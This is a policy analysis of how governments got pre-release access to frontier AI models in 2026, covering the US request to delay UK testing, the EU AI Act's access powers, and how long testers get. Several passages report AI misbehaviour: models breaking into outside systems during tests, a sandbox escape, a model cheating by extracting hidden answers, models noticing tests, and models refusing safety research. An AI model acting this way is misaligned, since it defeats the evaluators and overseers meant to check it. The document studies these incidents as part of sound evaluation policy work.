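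*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Politico's account came from unnamed sources, including a senior administration official who defended the request. The next day a British official, also unnamed, confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Anthropic and OpenAI would not comment, and the White House did not reply to either news organisation. The request is fairly well established because officials of both governments acknowledged it, but nobody has confirmed it by name and its text is not public.

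Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 is better documented. The company's announcement limited the model to American organisations, and Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, acknowledged that the institute did not have access.

The reason for the decision is less certain. Anthropic wrote that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to domestic and international partners "as quickly as possible", which suggests that the government had a say. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that a White House order prompted the restriction. But Mythos 5.1 came out more than three weeks before Politico's report, and no published account dates the request. Anthropic may have been following an earlier version of the request, or acting out of its own caution after losing two models in June.

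### The reported reversal and the November releases

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision, so developers could again give models to UK AISI before release. Reuters repeated the report, but representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to its questions, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). According to Butcher's summary of the Telegraph's report, the change followed private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, and covered Google DeepMind as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. Politico had named only the last two, so either the White House had approached Google too or the Telegraph was describing British access in general.

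The evidence for the reversal is weaker than for the request. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also treat access as restored, but they rely on the Telegraph. Their figure of 17 days is the time between two newspaper reports. UK AISI had been without Mythos 5.1 since 1 September, 40 days before the Telegraph's story.

The companies' later conduct is a better test of the reversal, though an incomplete one. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. SecureBio, a private organisation that assesses biological risks, had received the model on 26 October, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), and delivered its final report four days before the launch. OpenAI therefore gave outside testers about three weeks of access, starting 15 days after the Telegraph's story.

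The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the same model. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, describes tests with the cyber safeguards disabled. Ordinary customers cannot get that version, so OpenAI must have been cooperating with the institute by the end of November. The institute does not say when its access began, and it may have received the model in October or only after the launch.

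It is also unclear whether UK AISI had access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its release in November. That case would be better evidence about the reversal, because Anthropic is the only company known to have withheld a model from the institute.

### Whether this was already American policy

The senior official justified the request to Politico by saying that the developers are American companies and that reviewing models first had been "our policy with every new frontier model". The second reason poorly describes past releases.

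In 2025, after Trump took office, UK AISI tested the safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 before their launches. In April 2026, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* praised OpenAI and other companies for letting both institutes test models before release. If Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model that UK AISI did not get before release, the institute must have had access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before they came out in June.

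GPT-6 Astra is the most telling case because it came out after the administration had finished its framework. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from UK AISI. OpenAI published the card on the day of the release, and the card's change log does not list these results as a later addition, so the institute must have tested the model beforehand. Astra was also the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cyber capability, the highest level in its own scheme, so the order should cover Astra if it covers any model.

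These cases contradict the official if the policy made allies wait until a model was public. The official may have meant only that American agencies look at each model first and allies can follow before the launch. Astra's release could fit that second reading. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, confirmed that the company had gone through a "standard testing process" with the US government. UK AISI had limited time with the model and could not finish testing how well people could monitor it when it worked as an agent. That could be because the Americans went first, but testers are often short of time for other reasons, and neither government has published the dates of its access.

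The September request is a reason to doubt that the policy was old. If both companies had already been holding back every new model until the Americans finished testing, the National Cyber Director's office would have had little reason to ask them to do so. OpenAI was also complaining in June that no framework existed. The administration more likely came to prefer testing first over the summer of 2026 and did not apply that preference consistently before September.

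### The case for putting American agencies first

The White House said it wanted to make sure American systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). This is the usual reason cyber defenders want a model early and want few others to have it. A few weeks of restricted access would give the clearinghouse set up under the order time to get the worst flaws fixed before the model, or a list of the flaws it had found, could leak.

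GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards off, broke into UK AISI's hardest simulated company network in all 12 runs, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The network's designers had not planted any route in. It is reasonable to limit who has models this capable until defenders have had time to prepare.

The benefit of excluding UK AISI is much less clear. A British team that queries a model on the developer's servers does not slow down American engineers repairing software, and it does not need the American list of flaws. A leak is a real risk, but Anthropic had already given Mythos 5.1 to some American organisations when it left UK AISI out. The White House has not explained why a government institute with almost three years' experience of testing unreleased models would be a greater risk than those organisations. Security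 is a reason to limit access to a few recipients, but nationality is a crude way to choose them.

The official's other argument is that these are American companies. This matters because the US government can make a developer withdraw a model, as it showed in June, and Britain cannot. If a test reveals a serious danger, it makes sense for the government that can act on it to know early. The developers' staff and much of their computing equipment are also in the United States, so American agencies can test in classified facilities and send people to the company if something goes wrong.

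But the US government's authority over a company does not depend on its being the only tester. If UK AISI found a dangerous ability in the same week, it could tell the developer or CAISI, and the US government would have the same power to respond. A rule based on nationality would also be hard to apply to Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London and an American parent company. Britain could use the official's reasoning to claim the first look at models built in Britain. Washington would presumably refuse, and the two governments would again argue about who has more power over the company.

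### Objections from allies and developers

Britain's most direct objection is that its own systems are exposed too, because British hospitals, banks and ministries use much of the same software as American ones. After the December results for GPT-6.2 Astra, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience, as Constantin reports. The United States can answer that its head start helps everyone, because a software company that fixes a flaw usually sends the fix to customers in every country. An ally also loses little if attackers do not have the model yet.

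That answer works only if allies get access with time left before the public release. Repairing a common program does not fix a badly configured network in Manchester, and British defenders need to know what a new model can do to decide which weaknesses to deal with first. Britain may still have several weeks if the American review ends when the developer gives the model to partners and UK AISI is one of them, but if UK AISI has to wait for the general release, British defenders learn about the model at the same time as attackers. The administration could meet most of this objection by setting a date when allied testing may begin, which the order does not do.

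Allies also have to trust the agencies that test first. The NSA protects American networks but also spies on foreign ones, so it has a reason to keep some newly found flaws secret and use them. Nobody has shown that it has done so with flaws found using these models, and British intelligence agencies have the same incentive. Still, testing by one country first requires more trust than shared testing does, because for a time only that country's agencies know which flaws have been found.

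Another objection is that the United States would be shutting out some of the best testers. In May, Olson (2026) argued in *‘Dangerous’ Mythos Is Showcasing London’s AI Skills* that Britain was better placed than the United States to oversee AI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit UK AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. They also note that other national institutes and independent testers, including some in the United States, use Inspect, UK AISI's free testing software. Stan cites Bloomberg's description of UK AISI as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body.

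An American official could accept all of this and still want the United States to test first. Britain's skill at testing is a reason to include it, but does not decide the order. The NSA also knows things about foreign hackers and American networks that UK AISI does not, so the American tests are not simply a weaker version of the British ones. The objection is much stronger against excluding the institute altogether, because the developer would lose a chance to have a skilled team find faults before customers or attackers do, and American users would bear some of the harm.

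Developers, for their part, complain that a voluntary scheme can gradually become compulsory. The order disclaims any licensing power, and the White House insists that companies decide about releases. But OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to approved customers when the administration asked, and Anthropic had just experienced the effects of a directive. Cooksey expected the industry's fear of a compulsory system to persist after the signing. A company that wants British testers to examine its model may reasonably worry about the consequences of refusing to wait.

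The White House can reply that the companies were already restricting access themselves. Anthropic chose the first partners for Mythos Preview without being told to, and hardly anyone thinks a company should be free to give a powerful hacking tool to whomever it likes. OpenAI's decision to let UK AISI test GPT-6 Astra suggests that companies still had some freedom in early September. But the developers' independence never guaranteed Britain access, because a company could always refuse. The September request made British access depend on the White House as well, and the reported reversal does not commit the White House to staying out of the next release.

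## The European Union and other allies without early access

UK AISI had tested Anthropic's models for almost two years before the company withheld Mythos 5.1 from it in September 2026. No EU body had a comparable record. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, it left the EU's institutions out of the first group of users, and the European Commission spent the next five months asking for access. Unlike Britain, the Commission has the power under the AI Act to demand access to a model and fine a company that refuses.

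### Five months of talks over Claude Mythos

Schaefer reports in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (2026) that Anthropic gave the first version of Mythos mainly to American companies, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorganChase, and to some government agencies. European banks were among the most alarmed because they run a lot of ageing software, and the biggest American banks could already use Mythos to look for flaws in their own software.

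By mid-May the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier described "good exchanges" but avoided the question of whether the Commission had requested the model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. AI Office director Lucilla Sioli told a European Parliament committee on 6 May that the talks had not led to access. Anthropic had turned down an invitation to discuss the model with members of the parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because it came at short notice.

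Schaefer also reports that Washington opposed widening access at the time, on security grounds. That may explain why Anthropic did not add the EU in May, but not why it let UK AISI test the model in April and left out the AI Office. Harry Law, a researcher at Cambridge, suggested to Schaefer that Anthropic wanted only the best outside testers and as little risk of leaks as possible. He called the AI Office "an unknown quantity" and contrasted it with UK AISI's proven record.

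Commission officials were due in San Francisco on 28 May to ask Anthropic for access, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). That weekend the company told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, according to unnamed people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

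Less than two weeks later, the US directive against foreign users stopped the plan. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early testers, including Cisco and the security company Dragos, kept the preview version while ENISA was "cut off". However, ENISA had probably not started using the model. On 1 July the Commission confirmed that the invitation had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

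ENISA waited another ten weeks for access. On 10 September Regnier announced that the agency had access to Mythos 5 and was testing the model (The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026)). Selected partners had received it three months earlier (Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026)). Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1 nine days before the announcement, and ENISA still had no access to the newer version, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026).

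ENISA got access to Mythos late, as one of a group of approved users, to see how well the model finds vulnerabilities. This was not a pre-deployment evaluation of the kind UK AISI does. Regnier's announcement did not mention the AI Office, the EU's regulator.

### OpenAI's offer

In May, OpenAI approached the Commission and offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting software flaws. George Osborne, a former British chancellor who leads the company's work with governments, wrote to the Commission, and OpenAI began contacting member states. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* presents the offer as an attempt to gain an advantage over a competitor that was keeping regulators waiting.

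Schaefer writes that OpenAI was already sharing the model with the AI Office, companies and governments, as part of a plan that included security briefings by its engineers. But Regnier described an offer still under discussion, with no decision yet on whether the model would go to the AI Office, ENISA or the Commission's digital policy department. He gave no details of how the recipient would keep it secure.

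A limited group of customers already had GPT-5.5 Cyber, so OpenAI was offering to add the Commission to that group. By 10 September ENISA also had GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released a week earlier. Regnier did not say whether ENISA's access began before the release. OpenAI was quicker than Anthropic, but each company decided what to share and when.

### What the AI Act lets the Commission demand

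The Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, have applied since 2 August 2025. A company that learns its next model will be among the most advanced has to tell the Commission while the model is still in development. It also has to examine and limit the model's "systemic risks", broadly those serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that the Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but Mythos and Astra are too new to qualify.

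The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks, which it calls technical compliance dialogues. If these are not enough, the Commission can formally request the developer's documentation and any other information it needs to judge compliance, under Article 91 of the EU AI Act. The request must state the reason, the deadline and the fines for false or incomplete answers.

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act gives the European Commission the power to test a model. The Commission's AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can then evaluate a model to check compliance if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises it. Investigating a systemic risk does not require an information request first, so this route would probably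 be quicker in an emergency. The Commission can do the testing itself or appoint outside experts.

Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, the European Commission can require a developer to give access to a model's source code, its weights and the computers that host it. Evaluators can also ask to inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs, and to get every level of access that the company's own employees have. The developer must remove any restriction that would materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can order it to switch off logging of the evaluators' work. The regulation took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

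The regulation does not explicitly mention model versions without safeguards, but employee-level access without obstructive restrictions seems to include them. The access must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission would struggle to justify a demand for weights if it could answer its question by querying the model on the developer's servers.

If the tests raise serious concern about a systemic risk, Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission require the developer to reduce it. The Commission can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In urgent cases, the July regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if there is initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage.

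The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines for failing to give access to a model, even if the model turns out to be harmless, and for failing to answer a request for information. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and must give it at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings. The company can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

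### Whether the powers reach an unreleased model

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in July in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* that advanced models must be evaluated before they go on the EU market, and that her officials would soon be able to enforce the rules. But the duty to evaluate falls on the developer, and it does not imply that the AI Office may run its own tests before launch.

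The Act's definition of a general-purpose model is the main obstacle. According to the text in Springlex's *Article 75 Mutual assistance, market surveillance and control of general-purpose AI systems*, it excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they go on the market. The Act also defines a provider as someone who develops a model and places it on the market, wherever they are based, but the European Commission describes the rules as applying to those who place models on the market "in the Union". Read literally, Article 92 does not cover a model that its developer is still testing in California.

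Other provisions support a broader reading. Developers must notify the Commission while a model is still in development, which would be an odd requirement if the Act did not apply to models at that stage. The emergency power to prevent a model from reaching the market also makes most sense if it can be used before launch. One way to reconcile these provisions with the research exemption is to treat the exemption as ending when the developer stops experimenting and starts preparing a European release. This interpretation is plausible, but a company with a launch at stake would have good grounds to contest it.

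Even if the broader reading is right, the procedure may take too long. Suppose again that a developer has a model ready on 1 June and plans to release it on 1 July. The AI Office would have to send an information request, wait for the answer, find it insufficient, consult the Board and issue an access decision with a deadline. The Commission sent such requests to OpenAI and Anthropic by mid-October and was still assessing the replies in early December. At that speed, the model would be released before testing began. The powers could still help indirectly, since a company that expects compulsory tests after release may prefer to cooperate beforehand.

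The Commission has less leverage when a developer never offers a model in Europe. In May, Regnier said that the AI Office would make sure it got access to Mythos "if needed" once its powers began. In June, Virkkunen said that access would become mandatory where necessary, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Both statements are easier to defend for a model with European customers than for the US-only Mythos 5.1. ENISA got access to Mythos 5 five weeks after the powers took effect, but this is weak evidence that the threat of compulsion worked, because Anthropic had promised access in June and Regnier credited "constructive engagement".

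### If Washington objects

A developer could face contradictory orders if the AI Office demanded access to a model while an American directive like the one in June forbade the company to let foreign nationals use it. The July regulation makes no exception for this situation, but it allows the Commission to extend a deadline if the company gives good reasons, and under Article 101 any fine must be proportionate. A company that knowingly refused access would be acting intentionally, though it could argue that American law left it no choice.

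The company could avoid the conflict by keeping the model out of Europe. It would lose a lot of revenue by doing this with a general chatbot that has millions of European users, but little with a hacking model meant for a few dozen approved partners. The Commission's most severe measure is to remove a model from the market, which does not hurt a company that wasn't selling it there. The AI Act therefore gives the EU the least leverage over the kind of model that Washington is most likely to restrict.

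An informal request from the White House, like the one about UK AISI in September, would put the company in a weaker legal position. The company could obey the AI Office without breaking American law, so it could hardly claim it was forced to refuse. It might still refuse, because it could prefer a fine of 3% of turnover to another order to withdraw its models.

The Commission could try to get round a rule based on nationality by appointing an American testing organisation as an outside expert, since Article 92 does not itself require these experts to be European. It would have to consider whether the organisation had worked for the developer in the previous 12 months, which would count against many of the experienced ones. The US government might also object to the results leaving the country.

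Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, a French member of the European Parliament, told Schaefer that Europe cannot claim strategic autonomy if Washington decides which models it may see. Her colleague Sandro Gozi argued that Europe should not depend on private companies or foreign decisions to understand its own vulnerabilities. But the EU's leading developer, the French company Mistral AI, is far behind the American ones, so the EU cannot solve this problem with its own frontier models in the next few years.

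### How the Commission has used its powers

The Commission first used its new powers in August, when it sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The requests covered safety, security and how the companies train their models, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Virkkunen later said the requests also covered external evaluation, so the AI Office should now know more about which outsiders test each company's models.

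OpenAI and Anthropic attracted particular attention because of accidents during testing. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) takes this account from Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

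On 4 December Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. As of 6 December, the Commission had confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The investigations could partly settle whether the EU's powers cover unreleased models. Legal experts were already questioning the extent of those powers when Google disclosed a similar incident with a Gemini model in September, as Soares reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026). Some lawyers think the research exemption covers the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents because both happened during tests. But Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.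 If the Commission wins that argument, it will have a better case for examining other models before their release. If it loses, companies will be able to cite the same exemption when the AI Office asks for early access.

All the reported actions rely on requests for information. The Commission has not announced an evaluation under Article 92, and a shortage of testers may be one reason. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The team is still much smaller than Britain's, although the EU has much stronger legal powers. In July the Commission promised more capacity to evaluate models before release in its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (European Commission, 2026), and Virkkunen hoped to have that capacity in operation by 2027.

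### The fear that regulation drives models away

A common objection to compulsory access is that developers will respond by releasing their models late in Europe, or not at all. The best available data on this come from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a report by GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. The report covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and compares when each model became available in the United States, the EU and the UK. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK.

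The researchers then used public sources to find the most likely cause of each delay. They tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, apparently counting a model twice if it was late in both markets. Nine cases had another main cause, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for European languages. The fear that regulation keeps models out of Europe therefore has some basis.

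But data protection law was mostly responsible, especially the rules on training models with personal data. Britain and the EU have similar data protection laws, and the researchers think the EU had more delays because its regulators enforced the rules more aggressively and were slower to explain how they applied to AI. They found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused delays. A data protection dispute can force a company to change how it trains a model, whereas an evaluation mostly takes staff time and may delay a launch. Experience with data protection is therefore a poor guide to how companies will react to demands for access.

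The delays also rarely affected the best models. Britain never waited for the top-ranked model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of overall ability. The EU waited once, for 71 days, to use Claude 3 Opus through Anthropic's website, though European developers could build on the model from the start. Meta accounted for a disproportionate share of the delays, with about 26% of its releases late or missing in the EU. Delays became less common over time, and the researchers found none among models released to the public between January and May 2026.

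These figures cannot show what effect compulsory testing will have. They record when customers could use a model, not when a government could test it. A company could release a model in Paris and New York on the same day without showing it to the AI Office first. The data also end in May 2026, when the Act's rules for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months, and more than two months before the Commission could fine anyone under the Act. A developer that was content to talk to the AI Office informally might behave differently once it could be fined.

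The researchers suggest that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation. The Mythos case supports this, since the delay after the June invitation began with a US directive. But it is only one case, and Anthropic had excluded the EU's institutions before the directive existed.

### Agreements between developers and other allies

Allies outside Europe have mostly tried to make their own arrangements with developers. In October 2025 Anthropic signed a memorandum of cooperation with Japan's AI Safety Institute, covering evaluation methods and AI trends. At the end of March 2026 it signed one with Australia, agreeing to share findings about new models' abilities and risks and to take part in joint safety evaluations. The Australian agreement could more easily cover testing of unreleased models, but in its announcements Anthropic did not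 promise to give either country a model by a fixed date before launch.

Several other agreements from this period had little to do with testing. South Korea's memorandum with OpenAI, from October 2025, covered data centres and the Korean AI industry. India's agreement with OpenAI, from June 2025, was about teaching people to use AI. In August 2025 Canada signed a memorandum with Cohere, a Toronto-based developer, on using AI in public services. Singapore has more practical testing experience than most. In late 2024 it organised a red-teaming exercise with several developers, including Anthropic and Meta, but the models tested were already public.

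A company can also honour an access agreement only while it is free to do so. Under the June directive, a memorandum with Anthropic would not have let Japanese or Australian officials keep using Mythos 5. To be sure of access, these governments would also need a commitment from the US government.

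## Testing in turn compared with testing at the same time

The White House asked developers to let American agencies test first, which meant asking Britain to wait. How much an ally loses by waiting depends on how long each government's tests take and how long before release the developer has a model ready. By this calculation, even two tests in turn rarely fit into the time developers allow.

### How long each schedule takes

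Suppose that n governments want to test the same model, and that their tests take d₁, d₂, … dₙ days. Between one test and the next, the developer needs h days to close one team's access and set up the next team's. Sequential testing then takes

d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ + (n − 1)h days,

because n tests have n − 1 handovers between them. Parallel testing has no handovers and takes only as long as the longest test.

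If three governments need 30, 21 and 14 days to test a model and each handover takes three days, testing in turn takes 71 days (30 + 3 + 21 + 3 + 14). Testing at the same time takes 30 days. Some developers now replace their best models after about 70 days. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 73 days after Opus 4.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. If governments tested in turn, the last one would finish with a model at about the time its successor came out.

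The order of testing does not change the total time, but it changes how long the other governments wait. If the 30-day test goes first, the other two governments start on days 33 and 57. If the 14-day test goes first and the 30-day test last, they start on days 17 and 41. The others therefore wait longest when the government that wants the longest test also insists on going first.

Parallel tests can start on different days without delaying the end of testing. If the three governments start their 30-day, 21-day and 14-day tests on days 0, 7 and 14, they finish on days 30, 28 and 28. The 21-day test could start up to nine days late, and the 14-day test up to 16 days late, and testing would still end on day 30. The government with the longest test can therefore have a modest head start without extending the overall schedule.

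These figures hold only if the developer can support three teams at once. If it can support only two, the other two tests can run one after the other alongside the 30-day test, and everyone finishes by day 38. If all three teams had to share enough computing capacity for only one, their tests would take about 65 days, and running them together would save only the time spent on handovers.

A queue does the most damage when the developer has fixed the release date. If the model is ready W days before release, the first government has exclusive access for E days, and the handover takes h days, the next government gets W − E − h days. With 30 days available and a three-day handover, a first period of 14 days leaves 13 days, and one of 21 days leaves six. A first period of 27 days or more leaves no time, so the second government is excluded even though nobody has refused it access. Executive Order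 14409 allows American agencies 30 days, which would exclude any ally that had to wait for them, unless the developer left several weeks between the end of that period and the general release.

### How long testers get in practice

In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen collected the access periods that developers and testers had published up to April 2026. An AI model did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so some entries may contain errors. The table gives the main entries from 2025 and 2026 and adds SecureBio's later test of GPT-6.2 Astra.

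| Model | Tester | Time reported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | METR | about a week |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | 15 days (OpenAI's figure) or three weeks (METR's) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | UK AISI | under a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | two weeks |
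| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | CAISI | one week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | CAISI | one week |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | SecureBio | about three weeks |

Where the length of testing was published, the two government institutes had about a week or less each time, always with Anthropic's models, while private testers had one to three weeks. These cases are not a fair sample of all testing, and the figures mix days of access with days of work. For example, METR received its first version of GPT-5 four weeks before release, but its evaluation took three weeks.

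These periods are short by the standard European regulators have set. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Only METR's access to GPT-5 could have met that standard, and only if it lasted until the release. Twenty business days are four weeks, so the American 30-day period has room for only one test of the recommended length. Two governments testing in turn would need eight weeks, plus time for a handover.

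Even tests of about a week could not have run one after the other between 13 November 2025 and the release of Opus 4.5 on 24 November. UK AISI began testing on 13 November and continued for eight days, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model. If CAISI had started its week on 13 November and UK AISI had waited for it to finish, UK AISI would have had only four days with no handover, or one day with a three-day handover. Both institutes did test the model, so either their tests overlapped or CAISI had a version before 13 November. miclchen gives no dates for CAISI's week.

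Charnock and colleagues argue that teams with three weeks or less to test a model can use existing tools and basic attacks, which tend to find only obvious weaknesses. These teams usually lack the time to design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed.

Apollo Research, a private organisation that tests whether models deceive people, received one version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo found no egregious misbehaviour in preliminary tests, but the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, so Apollo thought it could learn little without substantial new experiments. Apollo expected those experiments to take a long time and gave no formal assessment, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6.

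METR had a different problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, because the model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR was trying to measure the model's "time horizon", which is how many hours a software task can take a skilled person if the model is to complete it half the time. METR (2026) estimated it at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered neither figure a robust measurement.

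METR did not blame a lack of time for this, but it noted that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Rewriting the tasks and running them again might therefore have narrowed the range, though a team with only a week can seldom do that.

A prepared team can still get useful results in a short time. UK AISI had three working days with Opus 4.6, which it used to test whether the model would sabotage AI safety research. It found no sabotage, and the model refused to help with safety research in 26% of interactions, compared with 60% for Opus 4.5. It did not examine other routes to harm. UK AISI had run similar tests on Opus 4.5 less than three months earlier, which probably explains much of the speed. A newer institute without ready-made tests would have learned less in the same three days, so a queue that shortens everyone's testing time hurts newer institutes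 most.

Some questions cannot be answered in any testing period before a release. METR wanted to know whether future models might learn to hide misconduct from OpenAI's monitoring. It concluded that a traditional pre-deployment test cannot settle this, because the tester needs deep access to OpenAI's internal systems. METR has also run longer risk assessments, from February to March and from August to October 2026. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists these separately from its reports on particular models.

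### Changes to the model between tests

Developers often keep training a model while outsiders test it, so two governments that test in turn may examine different versions under the same name. Anthropic saves "snapshots" of a model at various points in training, and UK AISI tested early snapshots of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

Differences between the snapshot and the released model can affect the results. UK AISI found that its snapshot of Opus 4.5 mentioned being in a test in 12.7% of interactions when it answered without step-by-step reasoning, compared with 26.5% for the older Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic later reported that the released version of Opus 4.5 made such remarks somewhat more often than the snapshot, so the institute's figure is probably too low for the released model. On sabotage, the institute's main concern, Anthropic saw no significant change and expected the same tests to find nothing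 in the final model, but it does not report that UK AISI repeated them.

Abilities vary between snapshots too. Anthropic found that some snapshots of Opus 4.5 did better on tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while others did better on cyber tests or tests of autonomous work. To be cautious, it based its assessment on the highest score any snapshot reached. Governments that test in turn can't easily do the same. If government A runs biology tests on an early snapshot and government B runs cyber tests on a later one, each might get the snapshot that is weaker in its subject.

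Disagreements are also harder to explain if the model changes between tests. When the American and British institutes ranked o1 differently in 2024, the choice of tasks was a plausible reason. If they had also tested different snapshots, nobody could have told from the scores whether the tasks or the snapshots caused the difference.

Testing in parallel avoids this only if the developer gives every team the same snapshot and keeps it available. But Charnock and colleagues point out that a model can change so much in the 20 business days before release that the version testers examined is too different from the one customers get. When governments test in turn, the last one is the most likely to receive the final version.

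Anthropic's testing of Opus 4.5 suggests a way round the problem. Red-teaming by biology experts and trials with human participants take a long time, so the company ran them on an early snapshot without the usual safety training. It then compared that snapshot with the released model on automated tests, which are much quicker, and concluded that the two performed equally well. Governments could do the same by spending most of their time on an early version and a day or two checking that the final one gets similar scores.

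### What a later tester gains and risks

A government that tests later can learn from the problems an earlier team had. While an outside partner was testing Claude Mythos 5.1, the model used a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, to read files outside. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model rates the incident as low in severity. Before starting, a later team that knew about the incident could strengthen its own sandbox, and one that knew about Sol's cheating could check its tasks for loopholes. When teams test at the same time, each may have to discover these problems for itself unless they tell each other as they go.

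When governments test a model in turn, earlier results can mislead the later tester. If government A reports no biological risk, government B may spend less time testing for it and overlook what A missed. Government B can limit this by fixing its main tests in advance and running them before it reads A's findings, but it then benefits less from A's experience.

Later testers can also check whether the developer's repairs work, but they need to try new attacks as well as repeat the old ones. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, for example, it tried jailbreaks that had worked on earlier models and found no material decline in the model's resistance. It then searched for new methods and found jailbreaks that the first tests had missed. These got the model to help develop exploits, so OpenAI added further protections.

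A government that tests later may find a problem too late to change the release. Even testers who go first often finish only a few days before launch. METR gave OpenAI preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before its release, and UK AISI had access to Opus 4.5 for eight days, ending four days before its release. A second government that started after either of them would have had less than a week.

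How much a late warning matters depends on what the developer has to change. OpenAI needed one business day to fix the flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent after its release, and a developer can usually update a filter on its own servers at any time. Retraining a model takes much longer, and withdrawing a model that customers already rely on is harder than delaying its release.

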